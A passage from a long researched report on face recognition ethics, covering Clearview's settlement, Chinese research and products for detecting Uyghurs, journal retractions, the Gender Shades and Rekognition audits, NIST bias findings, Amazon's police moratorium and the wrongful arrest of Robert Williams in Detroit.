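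A judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court overturned the approval on 13 July 2026. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one, and the court found that nobody had represented only the people who would get one. The three judges did not object to the stake itself or to the lack of new limits on Clearview's business. The case went back to the lower court without a settlement. Another ruling, in spring 2026, may make any new settlement smaller. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), people can recover damages under the Illinois act only once each, however often a company scanned them, even in cases already pending when the state changed the law in 2024.

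### Clearview in late 2026

Clearview still has government customers. Cushing and Masnick noted on Techdirt in July 2026 that US immigration authorities have spent money on it. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the app months before it published a notice seeking six accounts, without competing bids, for missing-person investigations, which are among the most sympathetic uses of face search.

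The ACLU settlement limits who can search Clearview's database, but not how much a search can reveal about someone. Kimery's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026) describes a tool that could take a face and automatically research the person's online identity, background and associates.

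## Research on recognising ethnicity and the surveillance of Uyghurs

Clearview's software identifies a particular person. Other researchers and companies have built systems that estimate a person's ethnic group from their face. Developers collect faces, label each one with a group, and train a model to predict the label of a new face. Police can connect such a system to their cameras and receive an alert whenever someone who seems to belong to a chosen group walks past. The system needs no gallery of identified faces, so it works even when police do not know who the person is.

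Chinese police have used this technology on Uyghurs, a group of about 11 million people whose home region is Xinjiang, in the north-west. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that, according to estimates cited by a UN panel, China was holding up to a million members of Muslim minorities in internment camps. China denies mass detention and calls the camps training centres.

### What the papers measured

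In the best-known paper on the subject, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to find the parts of a face that best distinguish Uyghurs, Tibetans and Koreans. The paper appeared in a journal owned by the American publisher Wiley. Four of the authors worked in China and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, at Curtin University in Australia. According to Coda Story, Chinese government foundations funded the study, and the researchers took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University, which teaches ethnic minorities.

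There were 100 students from each group, all aged 18 to 22 and photographed from the front in good light. The most useful area of the face was roughly T-shaped and included the eyes, nose and mouth. With this area, the method identified the right group 78% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. The photographs included no Han Chinese, who are the large majority in China, so the result doesn't show how well the method would pick out Uyghurs on an ordinary Chinese street.

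Another paper, presented at the Chinese Conference on Biometric Recognition in 2016, described better ways to tell Uyghur faces from Han ones. In 2017 a group at Xinjiang University, also with state funding, described a planned database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh "volunteers" in a paper that IEEE, the American engineering society, published.

Wang and colleagues found that their T-shaped areas were unsuitable for recognising individuals. People often defend face research by pointing to harmless uses such as unlocking a phone, but a method that only predicts ethnicity can't be used for that. Healy (2021) of IPVM, an American company that researches video surveillance, told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that ethnicity detection is not an extension of face recognition. A developer would need thousands of hand-selected Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours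 of work, so a company is unlikely to build it by accident.

### What the companies built

IPVM found much of the evidence about companies. Its *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reproduces a confidential test report that was public on Huawei's website. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* covers IPVM's joint investigation with the Los Angeles Times.

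| Company | Evidence | Company's reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Megvii | A January 2018 report recorded that Megvii's software, running on Huawei equipment, passed a test of a "Uyghur alert" | Huawei: it was only a test, with no real-world use. Megvii: its products are not designed to target ethnic groups | IPVM |
| Dahua | Its software for police offered "real-time Uyghur warnings" | It had earlier denied selling a function focused on ethnicity | Healy, Biometric Update |
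| Alibaba | A cloud service could recognise Uyghur faces in online images | It used the feature only in a testing environment | Healy, Biometric Update |
| Hikvision | It advertised a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han with at least 90% accuracy | A firmware update had removed the function | IPVM |

The Huawei report shows that the companies tested the alert, but not that they sold it, because it does not name any place where police used the system. There is separate evidence that police wanted such systems. The China Project's *'Automated racism'* (2019) summarises a New York Times investigation based on police databases, procurement documents and interviews. The investigation found that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018. In one month, a system in the city of Sanmenxia had checked 500,000 times whether residents were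 Uyghur.

China's foreign ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander" and said that face recognition in public places did not target any ethnic group. That second claim is hard to reconcile with a Shaanxi police department's request for cameras that could sort people into Uyghur and non-Uyghur.

None of these documents shows what happened to the people whom the cameras flagged, but many of them were probably not Uyghur. Suppose 1% of Sanmenxia's 500,000 checks were of Uyghurs, and the system was right 90% of the time for both Uyghurs and others. It would correctly flag 4,500 of the 5,000 checks of Uyghurs and wrongly flag 49,500 of the other 495,000, so about 92% of its alerts would be wrong. A more accurate system would mislabel fewer people, but it would not help Uyghurs.

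At least one company, SenseTime, partly withdrew. In 2017 it had set up a "smart policing" business in Xinjiang with Leon, a local surveillance supplier, and in 2019 it sold its 51% stake to Leon. The business said it would carry on and that its research team had already mastered the key technologies. Megvii told investors in 2019 that it had an AI ethics committee and listed an executive of the French company Schneider Electric as a member, but he told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

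We can only infer whether the academic papers helped any of these companies. Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had used the results of the Wiley paper or the Xinjiang University paper. The companies had far more money than the universities and could have collected their own photographs.

### What each gatekeeper checked

Several people could have questioned the Wiley paper before it appeared. Liu, the co-author in Australia, was involved "only technically", according to Curtin's findings reported in Times Higher Education. Curtin said he should not have claimed authorship on that basis. It also said it had not known about the research, so its ethics reviewers had no chance to object.

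Dalian Minzu University approved the study, but its approval letter was dated two months after the paper was submitted to Wiley. The consent form described the research's purpose only as non-commercial and did not tell students that their photographs were for predicting ethnicity. Some related research on Uyghur DNA had even less independent ethical review. For Better Science (2021) quotes a paper whose ethical approval came from the Institute of Forensic Science at China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

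The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, said that the paper had gone through a "stringent editorial process" and that neither the editors nor Wiley supported malicious uses. But the reviewers could see possible uses in the paper itself, which stated that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security".

Conference sponsors also had a chance to ask questions. In August 2018, Xinjiang University hosted a biometrics conference in Urumqi, the region's capital, months after Human Rights Watch warned about biometric surveillance there. Springer Nature, a large academic publisher, was a technical sponsor, published the papers and supported the best paper prize. Three prominent researchers from the United States gave keynotes. None of the papers was about recognising Uyghur faces, but one, from Xinjiang's police college and university,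 was about finding "extreme religion" content hidden in images.

Springer Nature told Coda Story that the conference had a good reputation for technical quality and provided a platform for open discussion. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, where one of the speakers worked, said its staff regularly present at international conferences. Microsoft, which had employed another, said it was not working with the Chinese government on surveillance. In these answers, none of the three said whether anyone had considered the conference's location.

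Imperial College London accepted sponsorship from DeepGlint for a face recognition competition, while the company's website advertised Uyghur recognition to police. The organiser said that he had not known this and would not take the company's money again, and in August 2019 Imperial removed DeepGlint from the list of sponsors. Reading the company's website, in translation if necessary, would have been enough to find this out.

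### Yves Moreau and the retractions

The Wiley paper attracted little attention until May 2019, when a doctoral student, Os Keyes, posted its abstract on Twitter. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, thought the journal's reply to the complaints was dismissive. He told the Internet Health Report (2022) that he and Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google in protest, then wrote to the editor and the publisher. He argued that researchers could no longer call such a use unforeseeable, because companies were already selling products that labelled Uyghurs.

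Wiley answered that the paper was "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology". It added that face recognition research had relied mostly on white faces and would benefit from including others. That gap is a good reason to test whether face recognition mistakes one Uyghur for another, but it is a poor defence of this paper, which was about identifying which people are Uyghur.

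The journal eventually acted, on narrower grounds. In September 2020 its *Expression of Concern* (2020) said that the authors dated their photographs to 2014, although images from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 article, and that one figure seemed identical to a figure in another paper. In August 2021 Curtin found that Liu had not shown that he had ethical approval or the students' informed consent, and asked Wiley to retract the paper. Instead, a note published under the paper's title, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), removed Curtin's name from the paper and stated that Dalian Minzu University had approved the research. The journal's *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024) raised more doubts about the dates but did not retract the paper.

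IEEE did retract a different paper that used the same faces, on the grounds that the database no longer existed and the authors had not answered when asked whether they had consent. By 2022 Moreau had requested investigations of about 60 articles and obtained eight retractions, seven for DNA research and one for ethnic face recognition. South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns* reported that Springer Nature withdrew four DNA papers because the authors could not prove that they had ethical approval. The authors disagreed with the decision. Eight board members of another Wiley journal resigned because its investigation was so slow.

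The grounds in all these cases were consent, approval or the accuracy of the record. Editors can establish these from documents, so decisions based on them are easier to defend than decisions based on a prediction about misuse. But these grounds, like the American review boards' rules, don't protect people who aren't in the photographs, even though the method could help police pick them out.

The Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* argues that Wiley's position is inconsistent. Informed consent requires telling people what the research is for. A publisher that accepts this requirement has accepted that how a technology will be used matters to the ethics of the research, so it can't also claim to be concerned only with the technology itself.

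Some experts think a whole group should have a say in whether its members' DNA is shared. In Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024), the geneticist Maria De Ungria argued that if Uyghurs do not want their DNA in a shared database, researchers must respect that. Martin Zieger, a forensic geneticist, preferred to remove data only when a journal had retracted the paper for lack of consent. His rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide who speaks for Uyghurs, but the data stays in the database until a journal retracts the paper.

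### Can reviewers police use?

The objection that reviewers can't predict how research will be misused is convincing for a new way to train neural networks, but much weaker for a classifier whose only output is an ethnic label, in a country where police were publicly asking for one. Reviewers are usually unpaid specialists who see little beyond the manuscript. They can't inspect a police contract or find out who will download a paper in five years, and most research on faces has both good and bad uses, so asking them to predict every misuse would produce arbitrary decisions.

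A second objection is about fairness to Chinese scientists. Some critics wanted journals and funders to boycott certain collaborations until the camps closed, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution*. Moreau told the South China Morning Post that studies of DNA profiling on any Chinese population were potentially toxic and should not be published. Ed Gerstner of Springer Nature replied that publishers should judge each paper on its merits, wherever it comes from. The bioethicist Nie Jing-Bao described the dilemma of scientists who want to do good research but must work within an authoritarian system.

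Moreau's own figures give some reason not to suspect Chinese researchers as a group. He found that as many as half of 529 Chinese papers on forensic genetics involved the police or the justice system. Roughly half or more therefore did not, even though the field exists largely to serve the police. A Chinese researcher who studies blurred photographs has no more control over Xinjiang than an American one has over the police in Detroit. Editors can avoid this unfairness by asking everyone the same questions: what the system predicts, who the subjects are, whether they could refuse, and whether the body that approved the study would also use the results.

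### Joseph Redmon and the new conference rules

In February 2020 the computer scientist Joseph Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military applications and effects on privacy. Redmon had created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast and popular program for finding objects in images. In a 2018 report on its third version, he and Ali Farhadi had written that vision researchers should consider the harm their work might do. They noted in a footnote that the US Office of Naval Research and Google funded the author.

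Redmon was discussing NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference whose organisers had just told authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of its broader impact. Redmon answered with his own decision, and added that hardly any face recognition research would get published if people took these statements seriously. Some researchers admired him. Others replied that the technology also had valuable uses and that the work would go on without him. Other developers did continue it, releasing a fourth version of YOLO that April.

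Under the NeurIPS rule, authors could write that a broader impact statement did not apply to their work. The statement's quality did not affect the paper's rating, although reviewers could separately flag ethical concerns. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample and found that authors discussed subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected all the statements and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. Neither study could show that writing a statement changed what researchers worked on afterwards.

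In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Its questions include whether authors have discussed negative effects and obtained any ethical approval they needed. Authors can answer "no" if they give a reason. The conference later adopted a code of ethics, which says that surveillance should not be used to predict protected categories such as race or religion. NeurIPS also tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, is less demanding. It encourages authors to discuss possible harms, and its reviewers can refer a paper for ethical review.

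The NeurIPS code would give a reviewer clear grounds to question a system for spotting Uyghurs on camera. But the code covers only papers submitted to NeurIPS, and researchers can submit a rejected paper to another conference or journal.

### The US trade restrictions

In October 2019 the US government put Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision, Dahua, Yitu and other Chinese organisations on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them with American technology. The government described them as "implicated in the implementation of China's campaign of repression" against Uyghurs and other minorities.

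A month after the listing, IPVM found that Hikvision was still marketing Uyghur recognition. Hikvision said in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting cameras with such software. But that December, a county on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). The contract does not show whether Hikvision delivered equipment with that feature.

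The restrictions had more effect on American suppliers. AP (2025) found that the flow of American technology to Chinese surveillance slowed considerably from 2019, after the sanctions and a public outcry. By then, that technology had given Chinese companies a foundation to build on. Some sales efforts continued, and in 2019 Dell and Yitu promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" for Chinese police. Dell told AP that it carries out "rigorous due diligence" to comply with export controls. Its answer addresses only legal compliance, and the law left a lot out. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that technology companies had lobbied against tighter rules.

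Export controls also do not apply to research that anyone can read or download. They could restrict the chips that SenseTime bought, but not its use of public datasets such as DukeMTMC.

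## Gender Shades and Amazon Rekognition, when outsiders did the harm analysis

Megvii, one of the Chinese companies on the US Entity List, also sold face software to developers under the name Face++. In spring 2017 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, who was at Microsoft Research when they published, tested whether Face++ and rival products from Microsoft and IBM worked equally well on women and men, and on people with lighter and darker skin. None of the companies' documentation gave results on any standard test of the task.

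### A test set of parliamentarians

The task was gender classification, which means labelling a face as female or male. A developer sends a photograph to the company's online service, which returns a label but does not identify anyone.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two existing sets of test photographs and found that about 80% of the people in one, IJB-A, and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail on most of them and its overall score would barely change.

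The two researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have a relatively high share of women, and government websites offer the portraits under permissive licences. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and each one covers people who look very different.

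The table shows the share of each group that each product labelled wrongly.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the products' errors. A company could still have argued that its product was ready for sale by citing its overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94% across the products.

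Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have produced this pattern, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. All three products again did worst on darker women, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker women. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, since the training data might have had too few examples of certain face shapes, or of the ways women in some countries present themselves.

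### The second test

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the results, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii's Face++ and 17.0% for IBM.

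Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.5%, while neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

Amazon's overall error rate in August 2018 was 8.7%, about where the first three named companies had been before the audit. This doesn't prove that naming those companies made them improve, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have been improving as well. The three named companies had published nothing about the problem, yet they were able to greatly reduce it within seven months.

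It is unclear how far the gains extended beyond this test. Gender Shades explained how to assemble the portraits, so a company could have built a copy and tuned its software to it. IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the labels its software assigned with at least 99% confidence, which left out the hardest faces.

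### Twenty-eight members of Congress

Rekognition also searches galleries of faces, and Amazon marketed it to police. In July 2018 the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs and used the service to search it for every member of Congress, at a total cost of $12.33. The software matched 28 members to photographs of other people (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

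Searching for 535 politicians among 25,000 faces takes about 13 million comparisons, so 28 false matches amount to one per 480,000 comparisons. That error rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but the search wrongly flagged about one politician in 19 as a possible criminal.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to get a false match, a share that large would have come up less than 2% of the time. Amazon suggested that people of colour might instead have been overrepresented in the arrest photographs, which would give the software more similar faces to confuse with theirs. This is plausible, and the ACLU's test can't rule it out. But police search arrest photographs too, so an innocent person would face the same risk whichever explanation is right.

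Amazon mainly objected that the ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80%. Matt Wood ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing division that sells Rekognition. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, defended the default as good for a broad range of general uses, but said police should use 99%. These percentages are scores on the product's own scale, so a score of 99% doesn't mean the match has a 1% chance of being wrong.

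According to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, Amazon said on 26 July that it guided police to use a confidence threshold of at least 95%, and raised this to 99% the next day. In June 2017 it had published instructions, written with a sheriff's office in Oregon, for searching arrest photographs with a threshold of 85%.

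### Amazon's answer to the researchers

Wood replied to Raji and Buolamwini in January 2019, in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He argued that facial analysis, which predicts attributes such as gender or a smile, uses different technology and training data from facial recognition, which compares faces. He concluded that a test of one could not measure the accuracy of the other. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agreed and complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that nearly all the press coverage had confused the two.

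The distinction is correct. A system can guess someone's gender wrongly and still find the right passport photograph, so the 31% error rate doesn't directly measure how often Rekognition would lead police to the wrong person. The error rate was still a reason to check whether recognition had a similar problem, particularly because the same company had built both features and sold them together.

Wood did report that AWS had classified more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, using a newer version of Rekognition than the researchers had tested, and found no significant difference in accuracy. He gave no error rates. He said AWS had also searched for faces from parliamentary websites among the million pictures in MegaFace and got no false matches at the 99% threshold.

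That second result is good evidence that a high threshold helps. If AWS used as many portraits as Buolamwini and Gebru, probably fewer than one such search in 420 would return a wrong person. But their set had only about 270 darker-skinned women, and for them alone the upper limit would be about one in 90. These were also well-lit official portraits, unlike most security camera pictures. And Wood did not say how many correct matches the software would have missed at 99%, which a police force would want to know before adopting the setting.

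### What the deputies saw

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was the first police agency known to use Rekognition. Its deputies could search more than 300,000 jail photographs. When Gizmodo asked about the 99% threshold, a spokesperson for the office answered, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold."

*How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, explains how Chris Adzima, a programmer at the sheriff's office, built the search tool in less than three weeks. Amazon's service returned a score with each match, but Adzima removed the scores from the screen and made the tool show five faces every time. He said that when a search had found nobody, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong.

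The tool would have been most useful to an innocent person if it had shown that nobody matched. Deputies could even search with an artist's sketch. For training, the office emailed deputies its policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed a search for O.J. Simpson that had returned a white man with a beard.

The office had a reasonable argument for not using a threshold, because it treated the results as leads and its policy barred deputies from acting on a search alone. One of its slides showed a correct match that scored 96%, which Amazon's recommended setting would have hidden. A detective said searches had helped him about three times in four. But an officer who sees five faces without scores has less information for judging a lead than the software could have provided.

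Amazon told Gizmodo that it was not irresponsible for police to use the product without the 99% threshold. So the company relied on the threshold to criticise other people's tests but did not insist that its own customer use it. It wouldn't say whether it tracked customers' settings. Wood had also written that AWS had received no reports of police misuse in over two years, but this is weak evidence, because deputies in Washington County did not have to mention a face search in their arrest reports, and defence lawyers who did not know about a search could not report an error in it.

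The vendor, the programmer and the deputies could each point to a safeguard that someone else controlled. Amazon had its written advice, and the sheriff's office had its investigators' judgement. This is closer to diffusion of responsibility than most of what happened earlier in the pipeline, although Amazon could have set a higher default threshold for arrest photographs, or refused to return matches below it, on its own.

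### What NIST found

Gender Shades tested gender classification, which left open whether face recognition also had unequal error rates. In NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences, Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. Unequal errors therefore affected both recognition and gender classification, although Amazon was right that the two tasks are different.

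The NIST results did not cover Rekognition because Amazon had declined to submit it, saying that the test examined an isolated algorithm and could not handle its cloud service. A NIST official told the Washington Post that other companies with similar services had managed to take part. Amazon said it was redesigning parts of the system so that it could be tested.

More recent figures appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report that draws on NIST data from March 2025. Among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was on average:

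- 23 times higher for people born in West Africa than for people born in Eastern Europe
- 4.6 times higher for women than for men
- 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35

False negatives differed much less between groups. The differences in false positives also compound across demographic traits. For the best algorithm, the false positive rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. NIST calculated these rates by comparing each person with others of the same sex, age group and region of birth. If a gallery held 1,000 people from the searched person's own group, those rates would produce about 0.07 false matches for the man and 20 for the woman. A police search should use a stricter threshold, which would lower both numbers but not necessarily the ratio between them.

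The most extreme ratios are the least certain. There are fewer photographs of older West African women, and countries differ in their cameras and in how often they attach the wrong name to a visa photograph, an error NIST would count as a false match. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, said in comments for the report that in practice his firm sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. He has an obvious interest in the answer, but he also has data that outsiders don't.

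Better accuracy has not reliably closed the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists tracked eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed all three of the ratios above, while SenseTime's widened. Some developers evidently know how to reduce the gaps, so it is harder for the others to call them unavoidable.

### Diversity in Faces

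Developers can narrow such gaps by training on more varied faces, which someone has to collect. Microsoft improved its gender classifier largely by balancing its training data, but it did not disclose exactly which faces it had added.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer. It contained about a million photographs with labels such as skin colour, estimated age and the distances between facial features. The photographs came from Yahoo's Flickr collection, which MegaFace also used, and IBM did not ask the people in them for permission.

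Illinois residents sued IBM in 2020 under the state's biometric privacy act, and then sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had obtained copies of the dataset. A federal judge in Chicago let the main claims against IBM proceed that year. In October 2022 a judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because what they did with the dataset did not take place primarily in Illinois. Consent was not the deciding issue. The photographs had passed through several companies in different states, and the law of the subjects' home state did not apply to the last companies to receive them.

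### The withdrawals of June 2020

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, all three companies limited their sales within days of one another. Their terms differed:

- IBM left the general face recognition market and shut down its online service.
- Microsoft said that it would not let police use its technology until Congress passed a law to regulate it.
- Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use, but continued to let organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children use Rekognition.

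Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, but had approved the technology for a US prison. No federal law had met the company's condition when the Federation of American Scientists published its report in 2026.

The moratorium Amazon announced on 10 June covered "police use", but when it appeared in the company's terms of service later that month, it applied only to criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found this by comparing archived copies of the terms. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 without giving a reason.

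The moratorium was still in force in the terms that AWS updated in May 2026. It bars police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to identify or find missing people. The terms also regulate "law enforcement agencies", a broader category that includes any government body whose main work is investigating and prosecuting crime. Such an agency must:

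- have a trained person examine the evidence independently before acting on a match that could affect someone's civil liberties
- train its staff to operate the system and interpret its results
- go through an independent review, such as getting a warrant, before sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in emergencies
- publish a description of how it uses face recognition

These duties go well beyond what Washington County's deputies received in 2019, but they do not require customers to use a minimum score, even though Amazon had insisted on 99% for two years.

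It is also unclear which agencies count as police departments under the moratorium. In January 2024 a government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project to find content such as weapons and nudity in images. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies and whether it had restricted the FBI's access to the face features. A spokesperson replied that nothing in the inventory showed a violation, which did not answer either question. Rekognition does many things besides comparing faces, so the FBI may never have used it for that.

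Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported that a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK police despite its moratorium. Amazon denied breaking the moratorium.

According to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance*, internal police emails show an AWS sales team promoting other firms' surveillance products to West Coast departments, including Veritone's software for tracking faces in video. The moratorium does not mention this role, and a company can stop supplying its own face comparison to detectives while still helping them find another supplier. Police also had plenty of alternatives, including Clearview and Idemia.

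### Equal accuracy for whom

Critics of audits like Gender Shades object that they treat unequal accuracy as the only harm. If the only complaint is that a system fails on Black women, the remedy is a system that recognises them better, which the police can then use to track them. The audit would have given the vendor free quality control. This partly happened, since all three companies used the results to improve their products, and IBM collected a million more faces.

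The auditors saw accuracy as only part of the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that accountability should also include consent and redress, which their paper did not address. Raji and Buolamwini warned that smaller gaps in accuracy would not remove the threats to privacy and civil liberties, and called for changes in how companies develop the technology and how governments regulate it.

Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies. The results gave opponents of police use evidence that the vendors had to answer. They don't fully explain the vendors' withdrawals in 2020, which came during nationwide protests, but a company that had heard only vague worries about surveillance would have found it easier to keep selling.

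The weakness of this approach is that a vendor can close the accuracy gap and then claim to have met the objection. In part of his 2019 reply, Wood pointed to a newer version of Rekognition in which AWS had found no significant difference in accuracy. Campaigners who want to limit the use of face recognition therefore need an argument that would hold even if the software were perfectly accurate. Snow made one in the post that reported the 28 false matches, when he warned that face surveillance could deter people from protesting or practising their religion.

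## The arrest of Robert Williams, and the wrongful arrests since

On 9 January 2020, three weeks after NIST published its study of unequal error rates, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in his driveway, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They wrongly believed he had stolen five watches from a shop 15 months earlier, and they jailed him for about 30 hours. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest that followed a false face recognition match.

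Williams's lawsuit produced sworn testimony about nearly every step between the theft and the arrest. The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which his lawyers wrote, so it presents his side. But city officials had already publicly conceded many of its main points.

### The video and the search

On 2 October 2018 a man spent two minutes in a Shinola shop in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded his face. A salesperson saw him much better, because they talked face to face in good light for about 25 seconds.

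Detroit police received the case within days but did nothing with it for five months. In March 2019 a detective, Levan Adams, began his investigation with a face search. He sent pictures from the video to an analyst in his department, who forwarded them to the Michigan State Police. Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time, so neither man had a rule for deciding whether a picture was good enough to search. The police chief later called the image "blurry".

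Jennifer Coulson, a state police examiner, took the request from a shared mailbox. She described the search under oath in the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). She chose one of three pictures and cropped out another person. The software ran two algorithms, made by Rank One Computing and NEC, on the state's collection of driving licence and arrest photographs. Each returned 243 faces, ranked by similarity. A third search, of an FBI database, returned nothing, and she did not ask why.

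An old licence photograph of Williams was ninth on Rank One's list, and he was not on NEC's list. When a lawyer asked Coulson what she had done with that information, she answered, "Nothing." No protocol required her to do anything. The software showed a similarity score under each face, but she did not look at the scores.

She instead compared features such as the nostrils, the tips of the ears and the lines of the cheeks, and found enough similarities to name Williams as a lead. She could not remember how many other faces she had compared. A senior colleague reviewed the result and agreed. But Coulson had sent her only the finished report, without the other 485 results, so the colleague could not judge whether somebody else looked more like the man in the video than Williams did.

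Williams's absence from NEC's list was only weak evidence that he was innocent. Krystal Howard, who manages the state's face recognition unit, said in a second deposition from the ACLU (2023) that the NEC software was "antiquated". As far as she remembered, the state police had used it since 2001 without paying for updates. But discounting NEC's results left the lead dependent on a single algorithm. The state also held a newer licence photograph of Williams, which did not come up as a likely match, and Coulson had not checked whether the photograph she used was current.

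Coulson said that her comparison was meant to find a "viable candidate" for the local police to investigate, not to identify anyone. After she sent her report, nobody in Detroit contacted her about it.

### The companies behind the search

The state police bought their search software from DataWorks Plus, an integrator that obtained the algorithms from Rank One and NEC. The police had no contract with either algorithm maker, which made it harder to establish afterwards what had happened. DataWorks gave Howard two different version numbers for the Rank One algorithm in use in early 2019, and she could not tell which one had produced the match.

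When DataWorks bid for a contract with the Detroit police, it warned that some pictures might be "unsearchable" unless someone corrected the angle and lighting. Howard testified that, as far as she knew, there were no set standards for the pictures her unit searched. Each examiner decided whether the features were clear enough to compare. The company thus left the police to decide whether a picture was good enough to search, the police left that decision to the state, and the state left it to the individual examiner.

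The makers of the algorithms were even further removed from the arrest. According to the ACLU complaint, NIST found in a study that Rank One's algorithms misidentified Black people far more often than white people. NEC did not submit software for that part of the study. Coulson could not have taken either fact into account, because NIST published the study nine months after her search. The study also used no surveillance images, so it could not have shown how either algorithm would perform on an image of a man in a cap filmed from above.

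### Why the line-up added so little

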